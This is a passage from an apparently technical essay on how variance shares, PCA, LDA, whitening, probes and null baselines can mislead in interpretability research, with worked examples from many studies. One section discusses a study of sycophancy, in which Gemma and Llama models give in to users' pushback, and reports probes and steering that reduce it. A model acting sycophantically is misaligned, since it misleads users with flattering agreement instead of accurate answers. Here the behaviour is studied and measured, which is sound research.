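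PCA can therefore separate meaningless classes if the labels follow the order of the points. Suppose the first half of the walk is labeled "before" and the second half "after". The first component separates the two almost perfectly, even though PCA doesn't use the labels. This separation would be highly significant in an ordinary permutation test, because shuffled labels no longer follow the order. A better null baseline would come from simulating many random walks of the same length, keeping the labels in order, and recording how well the first component separates them. The shape of the curve can't distinguish a random walk from a network that moves steadily from one state to another, because both produce similar curves.

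Neuroscientists met the same problem in recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss it in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on a 2023 study by Shinn. They explain that PCA finds wave-shaped components in any data that vary smoothly over time or space, and in brief signals that occur at slightly different times. Very different data sets can therefore yield much the same components.

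*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works out the case of shifted signals. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$ at its own strength $a_i$, but neuron $i$ is early by a small time $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t)=a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

The second term varies from neuron to neuron separately from the first, so PCA gives it its own component. The slope $z'(t)$ of a bell curve rises above zero and then falls below it, which looks like one cycle of an oscillation. Larger shifts add the second derivative and a third component. In recordings from a working-memory task, the second and third components related to the animal's decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading component, and the researchers judged them probable artefacts.

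Dyer and Kording also illustrate why the share of variance captured can't establish that data contain clusters. PCA uses only the means and covariances of the data, so datasets with very different shapes can have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording show this with a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Features that a network computes equally well

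An accurate variance share may still be a poor measure of how much a network relies on a property. Testing this requires a network known to compute two properties equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) built such networks in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*.

In their simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and computed two yes-or-no properties of them. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two were statistically independent, and the trained network got both right on every held-out example. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property explained, using the between-class share of the variance, $\operatorname{tr}(S_B)/\operatorname{tr}(S_T)$, estimated on held-out points.

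In the follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. On a plot of the first two components, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy property, and the hard one was not visible. When the researchers kept only the top two components, the network still got every answer right for the easy property, but its answers for the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

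The network used the direction despite its small share of the variance. The team took the difference between the typical activations with and without a property, and added multiples of it to the activations. A large enough multiple changed the network's answer about that property on every test item, and only extremely large multiples did more than barely affect the other answer. Changing the hard answers took a smaller shift than changing the easy ones, because the activations with and without the property lay closer together for the hard ones.

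Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two main causes. One is that networks learn easy properties first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more variance. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other is that there are several ways to compute a sum's parity through intermediate steps, and these spread the relevant variance over several directions. The gap disappeared when the team trained the hard property first and also counted the variance explained by all 16 patterns of its four inputs.

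Properties present in 10 per cent of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. The researchers suggest this is because networks learn common properties earlier, but the way variance is calculated must account for part of the difference. If the two group means are a distance $g$ apart and a fraction $p$ of the points has the property, the variance between the groups is $p(1-p)g^2$. At the same distance, a property present in 10 per cent of points has only 36 per cent as much between-group variance as one present in half. The variance between true and false statements is likewise smaller when few of the statements in a set are false.

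The bias depends on the network's design, so no simple correction would fix the score. In image networks without residual connections (shortcuts between layers), colour, the easiest property to learn, took up the most variance. In ResNets, which have these connections, shape took up the most variance for images of single objects, although these networks also learned colour first. When the simple networks were trained with the Adam algorithm and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the hard property took up slightly more variance than the easy one. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, properties that came earlier in the output tended to take up more variance in the final layers.

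Variance can still affect what later classifiers learn. The team trained new classifiers on a finished network's activations, using a label that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A large share of the variance may therefore indicate which property later training will rely on, even if it is a poor measure of what the network already computes.

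These experiments mostly used small networks with known tasks. Nobody has a complete list of the properties a large language model computes, so nobody can say how many of them account for as small a share of the variance as the hard property did. The experiments do show that a network can use a direction that accounts for only a small share of the variance.

### Outlier dimensions

Many language models have a few coordinates, often called outlier dimensions, whose values are far larger than the rest. Because PCA subtracts the mean, these coordinates cause problems only when their values also vary a lot.

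In the earlier example of two spherical classes in 4,096 dimensions, the first component classifies 97.7 per cent of points correctly, although it captures only 0.12 per cent of the variance. If one coordinate unrelated to the classes has a standard deviation of 64 instead of 1, its variance is 4,096, about as much as that of all the other coordinates together. That coordinate becomes the first component, with 50 per cent of the variance and 50 per cent accuracy. The class direction becomes the second component, with 0.06 per cent of the variance, but LDA is unaffected.

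In some models the extreme values occur mainly at particular tokens, such as the first one in the text. A coordinate that is 640 at one token in a hundred and zero at the rest has a variance of about 4,055, so it would dominate in the same way. The first component would mostly indicate whether a token came first in its text. Recording only one position in each text reduces this risk, and Poulis and colleagues did this by recording only the final full stop.

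A simple check is to repeat PCA without the most variable coordinates, or after dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example, the largest share of variance would fall from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, showing that the original figure described one coordinate rather than structure across the whole space. But dropping a coordinate from the analysis doesn't show that the network can do without it, since later layers may still use it.

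### When the leading component is a nuisance

Sometimes the first principal component reflects a real and widespread property, but not the one the researcher wants to study. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) studied document embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts so that similar texts lie close together. They used a multilingual model to embed summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French. The first component separated the two languages almost exactly, although the summaries came in pairs describing the same cases.

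The source of a text can have a similar effect. When the team used k-means, not PCA, to cluster summaries of congressional bills together with senators' Twitter posts, some clusters contained mostly one kind of text. They then applied a linear method that removes whatever predicts the language or source while changing the embeddings as little as possible. In one multilingual search test, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was their true counterpart rose from 18 to 83 per cent. The original embeddings had contained the content, but differences between languages had dominated the distances.

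Farquhar, Varma and colleagues deliberately created such a nuisance in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They applied the paired method from the 2022 work on truth to film reviews, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each review appeared once with the label "positive" and once with "negative". In the modified version, every prompt also ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review.

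Without the inserted word, the first component of the differences predicted the reviews' sentiment well. With it, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent, and the component predicted the inserted word instead. K-means did the same. Logistic regression trained on the true labels still predicted sentiment well, so the sentiment remained decodable.

Both members of a pair end with the same word, so anything that the word simply added to the activations would cancel in the subtraction. PCA must therefore have found an interaction, in which the effect of changing "positive" to "negative" depended on whether "Banana" or "Shed" followed. The experiment shows that the presence of a more prominent property can make PCA miss one it would otherwise have found, but it doesn't show that the word would dominate a PCA of the raw activations.

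A more natural distraction had the same effect. When the researchers added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, the first component predicted that opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the component may simply have registered whether the two sentiment words in the prompt matched. Not every distraction has this effect. In another test, they only described Alice's habit of answering wrongly about companies, and PCA still classified the company texts accurately.

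The wording of a prompt can also affect whether the first principal component separates true answers from false ones. On questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's first component classified answers poorly with a plain prompt and better with one that asked for a literal reading. The differences were less consistent in other models. A result from one template may therefore depend as much on the template as on the model.

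LDA handles nuisance variation better than PCA when that variation is unrelated to the labels, but not when it is confounded with them. A precaution for PCA is to test whether source, language, topic or length predicts the leading component better than the property under study does.

### What whitening changes and what it costs

If a few directions dominate the variance, researchers can whiten the data so that every direction has the same variance. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this to compare 44 vision and language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They argue that a similarity score in the raw space mixes up meaning with scale.

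They illustrate the point with an invented two-dimensional space of 64 points, each combining one of eight values of a first concept with one of eight values of a second. The score is the share of variance explained by adding up a separate effect for each concept.

| Invented data | Score before whitening | Score after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Both concepts present, no noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One strong concept plus noise | 0.813 | 0.509 |
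| Second concept missing | 0.991 | 0.564 |

In the last row, the raw score is 0.991 because the first concept has nearly all the variance. The second concept is absent from the space, so the high score doesn't show that both concepts organise it. Whitening gives each direction half the variance, so one would expect a score slightly above 0.5 when the concepts explain one direction fully and the other hardly at all. The example shows that whitening can drastically change a variance-based score, but not how much it changes the scores of trained models.

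Whitening also changes what the score means. For two equally common classes, the between-class share after whitening the total covariance is

$$\frac1d\cdot\frac{\Delta^2/4}{1+\Delta^2/4}.$$

In the earlier two-axis example, this score stays at 40 per cent however far we stretch the second axis, whereas the raw share went from 1 to 67 per cent. The score doesn't depend on units because it depends only on $\Delta$ and the number of dimensions, $d$, which makes it another measure of how well a linear classifier can separate the classes. It also can't exceed $1/d$, even for perfectly separated classes, so it can't show that a property dominates the space.

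Another drawback of whitening is that it gives noise as much weight as signal. Lampinen and colleagues warn in their follow-up that ignoring variance would introduce a large bias of its own. Their simple network produces only two answers from its last hidden layer, so at most two directions there can affect its behaviour, and whitening would give all the irrelevant ones equal weight. Something similar may have happened in Shang and colleagues' comparison of 44 models, which measured how closely pairs of models agreed on the direction from one item to another. For vision models, average agreement fell from 0.69 with 20 principal components kept before whitening to 0.61 with 100 and 0.45 with 500. The later components may well be noisier, but they could also contain real differences between the models.

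Whitening also requires a good estimate of the covariance. Suppose a researcher whitens a spherical cloud in 4,096 dimensions using 8,192 points. The true variance is 1 in every direction, so no correction is needed, but the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9 by the Marchenko–Pastur formula. After whitening, new points have nearly 12 times their true variance in some directions and about a third of it in others. Whitening fails completely when there are fewer points than dimensions. For example, whitening 400 activations in 4,096 dimensions with their own covariance (inverted only in the directions where they vary) puts every point at the same distance from every other, so any clusters disappear.

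Shang and colleagues avoided this by first reducing each model to at most 500 principal components and then fitting the whitening on 10,000 items. This makes the estimate far more stable, but it keeps only the directions with the most variance. A property that accounts for little of the variance, like the hard one in the small networks, could be lost before whitening can restore it.

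## Studies that measure both scores on the same model

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports both scores for two language models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. Held-out probes detect sycophancy about equally well in both models, scoring between 0.91 and 0.98 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But the LDA direction holds 0.1 per cent of the variance in Gemma and 84.7 per cent in Llama.

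### Sycophancy in Gemma and Llama

The team studied replies in which a model gives in after its user pushes back. In factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user answers with one of ten stock phrases such as "That's not correct." In opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant first takes a neutral position. GPT-5-mini wrote 3,000 openings of each kind, and Gemma or Llama wrote the reply to the pushback. GPT-5 labelled each conversation, and a human annotator agreed with 88 per cent of the labels in a random sample. For each model and kind of conversation, the team kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples of similar average length.

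They recorded the activations at the token that ends the reply and trained logistic regression probes on 80 per cent of the examples. Their score is the AUC, another name for the AUROC: the chance that a sycophantic example outscores a non-sycophantic one. The figures are averages over five random splits:

| Model | Training examples | AUC on factual examples | AUC on opinion examples |
|---|---|---|---|
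| Gemma | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on one of the two kinds of sycophancy works well on the other in Gemma but poorly in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two kinds in much the same way, while Llama represents them differently.

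Steering supported the same conclusion. The team added the mean-difference vector for one kind of sycophancy to the model's activations while it wrote its reply. In Gemma, the rate of factual sycophancy changed by up to 68 percentage points with the factual vector and 64 with the opinion vector, while opinion sycophancy changed by up to 80 points with the opinion vector and 82 with the factual vector. In Llama, factual sycophancy changed by 22 points with the factual vector and 11 with the opinion vector, and opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with the opinion vector and 19 with the factual vector. The two vectors are about 33 degrees apart in Gemma and 96 in Llama.

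The team then tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama. A single vector made from both kinds lowered the factual rate to 11 per cent and the opinion rate to 14 per cent. Two separate vectors, each with its own strength, lowered them to 9 and 7 per cent. Some of the improvement over the single vector may come from searching over two strengths instead of one.

### The discriminant plot

None of these results depends on a variance share. The shares come from a plot of the final layer, in which one axis is the LDA direction and the other is the leading principal component of what remains after that direction is removed. Baez and colleagues infer from this plot that sycophancy is the dominant axis of variation in Llama and a very minor one in Gemma.

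The classes look extremely well separated along the LDA axis. The gap between their means, measured in within-class standard deviations (Cohen's d), is 9.36 in Gemma and 6.44 in Llama. For two bell curves of equal width with a gap of $g$,

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

With a gap of 6.44, only about three pairs in a million would be in the wrong order, so the AUC would be almost exactly 1. The probes trained on both kinds of conversation have AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98, which correspond to gaps of about 2 to 3.

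Overfitting is a likely reason for the difference, although this is an inference. The two kinds of conversation together give 2,000 points per model, and Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Gemma-3-12B very probably has more than 2,000 dimensions as well, since the smaller Gemma-2-9b has 3,584. With fewer points than dimensions, LDA can project every point in a class to the same value, and Baez and colleagues do not say that they held out the plotted points. How much overfitting widens the gap depends on the version of LDA. The gap can still be very large with slight shrinkage, whereas Fisher's formula with a pseudo-inverse of the within-class covariance would give randomly labelled points from spherical noise a gap of only about 2. The layers may also differ, since the team does not specify which layer the AUCs come from.

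Overfitting can't easily explain Llama's 84.7 per cent. LDA overfits mainly by using directions in which the points hardly vary, which lowers the share of variance along the LDA direction. Taken at face value, a gap of 6.44 along a direction with 84.7 per cent of the variance means that the difference between the class means accounts for 77 per cent of all the variance. With 2,000 points, chance adds almost nothing to that figure. At most 23 per cent would then be variation within the classes, so even the plain mean-difference direction should reach an AUC of about 0.995 on new conversations. Both kinds of sycophancy would also have to lie along this axis, which is hard to reconcile with a transfer score of 0.61.

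Llama's final layer may really be organised this way, with the probe scores coming from other layers. The result could also come from a mismatch of units. LDA software often rescales its output so that the within-class standard deviation is 1. Dividing the variance of those rescaled scores by the total variance of the activations gives a number that depends on the size of each model's activations, rather than a share of variance. The code is public, so someone could check this by recomputing the share along a direction of length one and drawing the plot with held-out conversations.

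The 0.1 per cent figure for Gemma is for the LDA filter. It may be much higher for the mean-difference direction, which the team used for steering.

The same plot shows that a property can be almost perfectly decodable and still be missing from the leading component. After the LDA direction is removed, one component holds 46.6 per cent of Gemma's variance. Factual and opinion conversations overlap along this component, although a linear probe distinguishes them with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. The component could reflect an outlier dimension.

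Baez and colleagues also trained a classifier on word frequencies in the replies, without activations. Its AUC was 0.97 on factual examples and 0.91 on opinion examples for Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama. Sycophantic replies often open with stock phrases such as "You are absolutely right", and the team recorded activations after the model had written the reply. Most of the probe's success in Gemma could therefore come from recognising the wording of a finished reply.

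### One model, several kinds of truth

The variance shares that Poulis and colleagues report for true and false statements are easier to interpret, because they scaled each truth direction to length one. They also tested every probe on held-out statements. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, four of their nine tasks gave these results:

| Task | Variance along the truth direction | Largest share along any perpendicular direction | Held-out AUROC |
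|---|---|---|---|
| One fact ("The city of Paris is in France.") | 17.0% | 29.3% | About 1.0 |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% | About 1.0 |
| How many of two cities are in a country | 3.3% | 11.6% | About 1.0 |
| How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% | 42.6% | 0.82 |

Between the second task and the third, the variance share falls by a factor of nine and the AUROC doesn't change. Tasks with similar shares, of about 1 per cent, can also differ in how well true and false statements separate. For sums with a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", the truth direction accounts for 1.0 per cent of the variance, slightly less than for the five-city task. Yet correct and incorrect sums are visibly separate when plotted, while the five-city statements are almost completely mixed.

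The AUROC is also limited, because it can hardly rise once the classes are well separated. A gap of 4 standard deviations already gives an AUROC of 0.998. The distance between true and false statements could therefore differ greatly across the first three tasks with almost no change in the AUROC.

### Accuracy as components are added

A more informative test combines the two scores. The researcher runs PCA, trains classifiers on increasing numbers of the leading components, and plots held-out accuracy against the number of components or the share of variance they explain.

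Orzechowska and Baayen (2026), in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, drew such curves for 7,997 Polish word forms. They used fastText vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of 300 numbers learned from the texts it occurs in. They ran LDA on the first 2, 5, 10, 50 and so on up to all 300 principal components, and tested it by leaving out one word at a time. The first 50 components hold 55 per cent of the variance, and the first 100 hold 73 per cent.

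| Property | Components needed to come close to the best accuracy | Accuracy with all 300 | Always guessing the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | About 10 | 99% | 49% |
| Person | About 50 | 99% | 60% |
| Case | About 50 | 89% | 28% |
| Aspect (whether a verb presents an action as complete) | About 100 | 97% | 60% |
| Number of consonants at the start of the word | At least 200 | 81% | 57% |
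| Markedness (how far those consonants depart from the order most languages prefer) | At least 250 | 82% | 30% |

Tense and aspect have nearly the same accuracy in the full space, but tense needs about 10 components and aspect about 100. Full-space accuracy can't show this difference, and neither can the leading components' share of the variance, which is the same for every property. If accuracy rises early as components are added, the leading components contain the property. If it climbs slowly, many components each add a little. If it jumps late, as in the earlier five-component example, the property depends on a direction of small variance.

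These curves still have some weaknesses of both scores. Rescaling the axes changes the order of the components. Extra components can also lower LDA's held-out accuracy when training points are few, so a falling curve doesn't mean the later components are useless. Orzechowska and Baayen have about 27 words per dimension, which is enough to keep the second problem small.

Their test has a different weakness. The 7,997 forms belong to only 418 dictionary words, about 19 each. Nearly all the forms of a word begin with the same consonants, so the training data usually include many other forms of the same word with the same label. LDA could therefore do well on the last two properties just by recognising which word a form belongs to. By Cover's count, a hyperplane in 300 dimensions can separate practically any division of 418 points into two classes, and in 208 dimensions it can separate half of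 them. If the forms of each word lie close together, assigning each dictionary word to one of two classes at random might therefore produce a similar curve, with high accuracy only after about 200 components. Holding out all the forms of a word together would test whether LDA relies on this shortcut. The shortcut helps much less with tense, person and case, which vary among the forms of a single word.

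FastText also builds its vectors partly from short strings of letters, so they contain some direct information about a word's spelling. Word2vec, which treats each word as a single unit, scored 61 per cent on markedness against a baseline of 29, and its curves had broadly the same shape.

### When 64 components seem to be enough

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, measured two points on such a curve. They trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information, using 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit. For the mean-difference direction, using only the first 64 principal components instead of all of them changed the AUROC by less than one percentage point. The 64th component holds well under 1 per cent of the variance, and they argue that later components can add little of use.

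Yao and colleagues made this comparison only for the mean-difference direction, then also used 64 components for their logistic regression and support vector probes, which could have lost more accuracy. The mean-difference direction weights each component by the raw gap between the classes, so a component with small variance hardly counts even when it separates them well. In the five-component example, dropping the last component lowers the accuracy of the mean-difference direction from 76.3 to 75.4 per cent, and that of LDA from 98.1 to 75.4 per cent.

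Even if the 64th principal component explains little variance, the components after it can together explain a lot. For example, 5,000 later components that each explained 0.01 per cent would account for half the total variance.

### Predicting the activations from the properties

Accuracy curves still cover one property at a time, and a property may be decodable only because it is correlated with another. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by reversing the direction of the probe. Its encoding probe uses regression to predict the activations from a list of properties together, and measures the share of variance left unexplained on held-out data. The researchers then drop one property, refit the regression and record how much the unexplained share rises.

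With a single set of class labels, the best prediction for each point is the mean of its class, so the fraction of variance explained is the between-class share, $\operatorname{tr}(S_B)/\operatorname{tr}(S_T)$. The encoding probe extends this measure to many properties at once, measuring for each property only the variance that the others cannot explain.

Shen and colleagues applied the encoding probe to wav2vec2, a speech model, using about 230,000 short frames from audiobook recordings. At the best layer for each property, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent (both averaged over classes). The encoding probe gave the opposite order, since dropping the speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than dropping the speaker did.

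The two methods differed most in a version of the model that the team had trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, the speaker accounted for nearly all the variance, and dropping the speech sounds made almost no difference, but an ordinary probe could still identify the sounds well above the baseline. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their small networks.

The method also helps separate correlated properties. Grammatical categories are easy to predict from word identity, so a probe that decodes grammar may only be picking up word identity. Shen and colleagues found that dropping the grammatical properties raised the unexplained variance even when the regression included word vectors, both for the text model BERT and for the speech models. Dropping the word vectors always had a larger effect.

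Variance that two properties explain equally well is credited to neither, so dropping them one at a time can understate the contribution of both. The results also depend on how many numbers represent each property. Shen and colleagues represented words with 100-number vectors. When they cut these to 25 numbers, the contribution of words fell to 57 per cent of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29 per cent. They therefore trust comparisons of one property across models more than rankings of properties within a model. An encoding probe on the sycophancy data could include the words of the reply and the kind of conversation, and show how much variance sycophancy explains beyond them.

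### Which truth directions carry over to new data

If a direction represents truth in general, it should classify statements on topics and in formats that were not used to find it. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported that truth directions generalized across several sets of simple factual statements. They proposed the mean-difference direction and a covariance-corrected version of it, which is LDA.

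*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 forum post by a researcher writing as mishajw, compared eight probing methods on 18 datasets, using the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Four methods learned from true and false labels, while the other four, including plain PCA, used labels mainly to decide which end of the direction meant "true". A probe's score was its accuracy on a new dataset divided by the best accuracy of any probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36 per cent of the probes scored above 80 per cent. The best probe, a mean-difference direction trained on a topic-classification dataset, scored 92.8 per cent.

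Methods that used labels did somewhat better on new datasets than those that didn't, although most of the differences were small. PCA improved markedly when the researcher first subtracted each question's average activation from the activations for its answers. As a commenter suspected, the measure can make poor performance look good. If the best probe on a dataset with two equally likely answers reaches only 62.5 per cent accuracy, guessing scores 80 per cent on this measure. The researcher, who had not published the best accuracies, replied that they had looked sensible.

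LDA was the clear exception. It beat the mean difference on the dataset used for training but did worse than every other method on new datasets. A *Geometry of Truth* author replied that their team had found the same thing.

The reason may be that LDA learns which noise to cancel, and the noise changes between datasets. In the earlier example from Haufe and colleagues, LDA gives weight to a second axis only because its noise is negatively correlated with the noise on the first. Suppose that a new dataset has the same class means but the correlation has the opposite sign:

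| Direction | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy with the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mean difference | 93.1% | 93.1% |

The second axis now adds noise instead of removing it, so higher held-out accuracy on one dataset can accompany lower accuracy on the next, even without overfitting in the usual sense.

More recent studies report weaker transfer in general. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The mean-difference direction, a method that separates truth from grammatical polarity, and a supervised form of PCA all did poorly on topics outside their training data. However, more than a quarter of the statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and the correct answer for those was "neither".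 The three methods had learned only from true and false statements and often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false. Their low scores therefore reflect both poor transfer to new topics and misclassified invented statements, and they aren't comparable with the scores from the forum post.

The paper's own method, which learns separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither" and examines every token, transferred better. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which casts some doubt on reading truth from a single axis.

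Poulis and colleagues studied only true and false statements and still found that a probe trained on one kind of statement can fail on another. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". It separated them almost perfectly but with true and false reversed, so it had learned something other than truth. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both kinds of statement correctly. At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city counting task scored 0.57 on the five-city task, while a probe trained on the five-city task itself scored 0.82. Adding "Is the following correct?" and a cue for the answer made the truth direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original one.

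A probe trained on sums with one operation reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simpler factual tasks but did much worse on longer sums, so the failures did not simply follow the boundary between subjects. Researchers who claim that a truth direction "generalises" therefore need to specify the layer, the prompt and the task difficulty.

Successful transfer doesn't show that two datasets share one direction either. In the work on rhetorical questions, probes trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit, or the reverse, had AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8. But when Yao and colleagues ranked the same questions with both probes, the top fifths of the two rankings often shared less than a third of their questions, compared with the fifth expected by chance. The two directions were roughly 65 to 80 degrees apart. Some of that angle may be sampling noise, as the Reddit training set has only 384 examples,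 but the top-ranked questions also differed in kind. In one of the models, the Reddit probe's top questions tended to carry a long argument forward, while the Twitter probe's tended to be short outbursts such as "Wait, what?"

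## Tests against random categories, random weights and word counts

A high accuracy, a right angle between two directions or a neat triangle in a plot is evidence about a trained network only if the same procedure gives a different result when the structure is absent. Researchers can remove the structure in several ways, and each rules out a different explanation for the result.

### What each baseline rules out

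| Baseline | What stays the same | If the result survives |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the class sizes | The procedure produces it by fitting chance |
| Invented categories | The activations and the way the categories nest | The categories need not mean anything |
| Untrained network | The inputs and the architecture | Training did not create it |
| Classifier on the raw input | The texts and the labels | The words alone are enough |

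The permutation tests described earlier, which shuffle the labels, cannot rule out that a result comes from something correlated with the label, such as sentence length. Invented categories provide a similar test for claims about shape, such as the claim that categories form triangles.

An untrained network still preserves much of the information in its input, because random weights rarely send two different words to the same activations. A probe can therefore often use these activations to tell words apart. Giving every word its own random vector is a more drastic test, because it removes all resemblance between related words.

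In the sycophancy study, a word-frequency baseline was nearly as accurate as the probes on Gemma. When the two match this closely, the probe's accuracy is no evidence of anything beyond the wording, though the network may still have the property.

### Control tasks

In language-model probing, the idea goes back largely to John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 paper *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worried that a flexible probe might learn a task by itself, using the activations only to recognise words. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gives each word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

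On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a small neural network tagged parts of speech about equally well. The neural network was much better at the random tags, so its selectivity was much lower. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, but lower selectivity.

A control task differs from an ordinary shuffle because each word keeps the same random label, so the label carries over to new sentences that contain the word. The check needed for the Polish word forms, which assigns a random class to each dictionary word, is a control task. If the test words never occur in training, accuracy on random tags falls to chance, and the control adds little to held-out testing.

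Later researchers disagreed about what low selectivity implies. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that to measure how much information a representation contains, one should use the most accurate probe available, however flexible, because a weaker one would underestimate the amount. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how few bits it takes to transmit the labels using a probe, which also penalises memorisation. The disagreement is partly about what a probe is meant to measure. A probe that can memorise random tags has not necessarily memorised the real ones, but its accuracy alone can't show whether it has.

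### Category vectors in Gemma

The best-documented dispute over null baselines concerns Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied the last step of Gemma-2B, where the model compares its final activation $\lambda(x)$ with an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary:

$$P(y\mid x)\propto \exp\!\left(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)\right).$$

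Gemma-2B has about 256,000 output vectors of 2,048 numbers each. Only the products $\lambda^\top\gamma$ affect the output, so the scale of the axes is as arbitrary here as before any other weight matrix, and angles between output vectors mean nothing until someone fixes it. Park and colleagues do so by whitening over the whole vocabulary:

$$g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y)-\bar\gamma\right).$$

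They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy of kinds. The category "mammal" contains every word below it, and all of these words also belong to "animal". They kept 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

For a category $w$ whose whitened words have mean $\mu_w$ and covariance $\Sigma_w$, the category vector is

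$$\ell_w=(u_w^\top\mu_w)\,u_w,\qquad u_w\propto\Sigma_w^{-1}\mu_w .$$

This is close to the two-class LDA formula. The rest of the vocabulary averages roughly zero after centring, so $\mu_w$ is roughly the difference between the two class means, but the covariance comes from the category alone. Most categories have far fewer words than dimensions, so the researchers shrink $\Sigma_w$. The length of $\ell_w$ is the average position of the category's words along $u_w$.

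The theory starts from what such a vector ought to do. Adding the "animal" vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds, so every animal word must have the same product with it. Park and colleagues prove that an ideal "mammal" vector must then equal the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular part. For any category $z$ inside $w$,

$$\ell_w\perp(\ell_z-\ell_w).$$

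If the model can give mutually exclusive categories any combination of probabilities, the categories should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

The measurements seemed to fit. A map of the cosines between category vectors reproduced the WordNet tree, and the step from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the step from grandparent to parent. Park and colleagues added a second model, LLaMA-3, in the version they presented at ICLR 2025.

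### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the published code on categories that should not have this geometry. One set contained five lists of roughly a hundred unrelated objects each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots showed much the same right angles and simplices as the plots for animals. The shapes also remained when they replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones.

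They explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens, $a$ to $f$, in a space with at least six dimensions. Whitening can make the six vectors perpendicular and of equal length, whatever they were before. Now invent a hierarchy. Tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ are "bleggs", the others are "rubes", and the three bleggs are a "lant", a "nant" and a "blip" respectively. With vectors of length one, the category vectors are

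$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}=\tfrac13(a+b+c),\qquad \ell_{\text{lant}}=a,\qquad \ell_{\text{nant}}=b .$$

The product $\ell_{\text{blegg}}^\top\ell_{\text{lant}}$ is $1/3$, and so is $\ell_{\text{blegg}}^\top\ell_{\text{blegg}}$. The difference $\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}}$ is therefore exactly perpendicular to $\ell_{\text{blegg}}$, and so is $\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{nant}}$. The hierarchy satisfies the predictions although nobody consulted the model about bleggs. (Centring the six vectors subtracts the same amount from each product, so it doesn't affect the result.)

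Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its output vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other. But Golechha and colleagues point out that random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.022.

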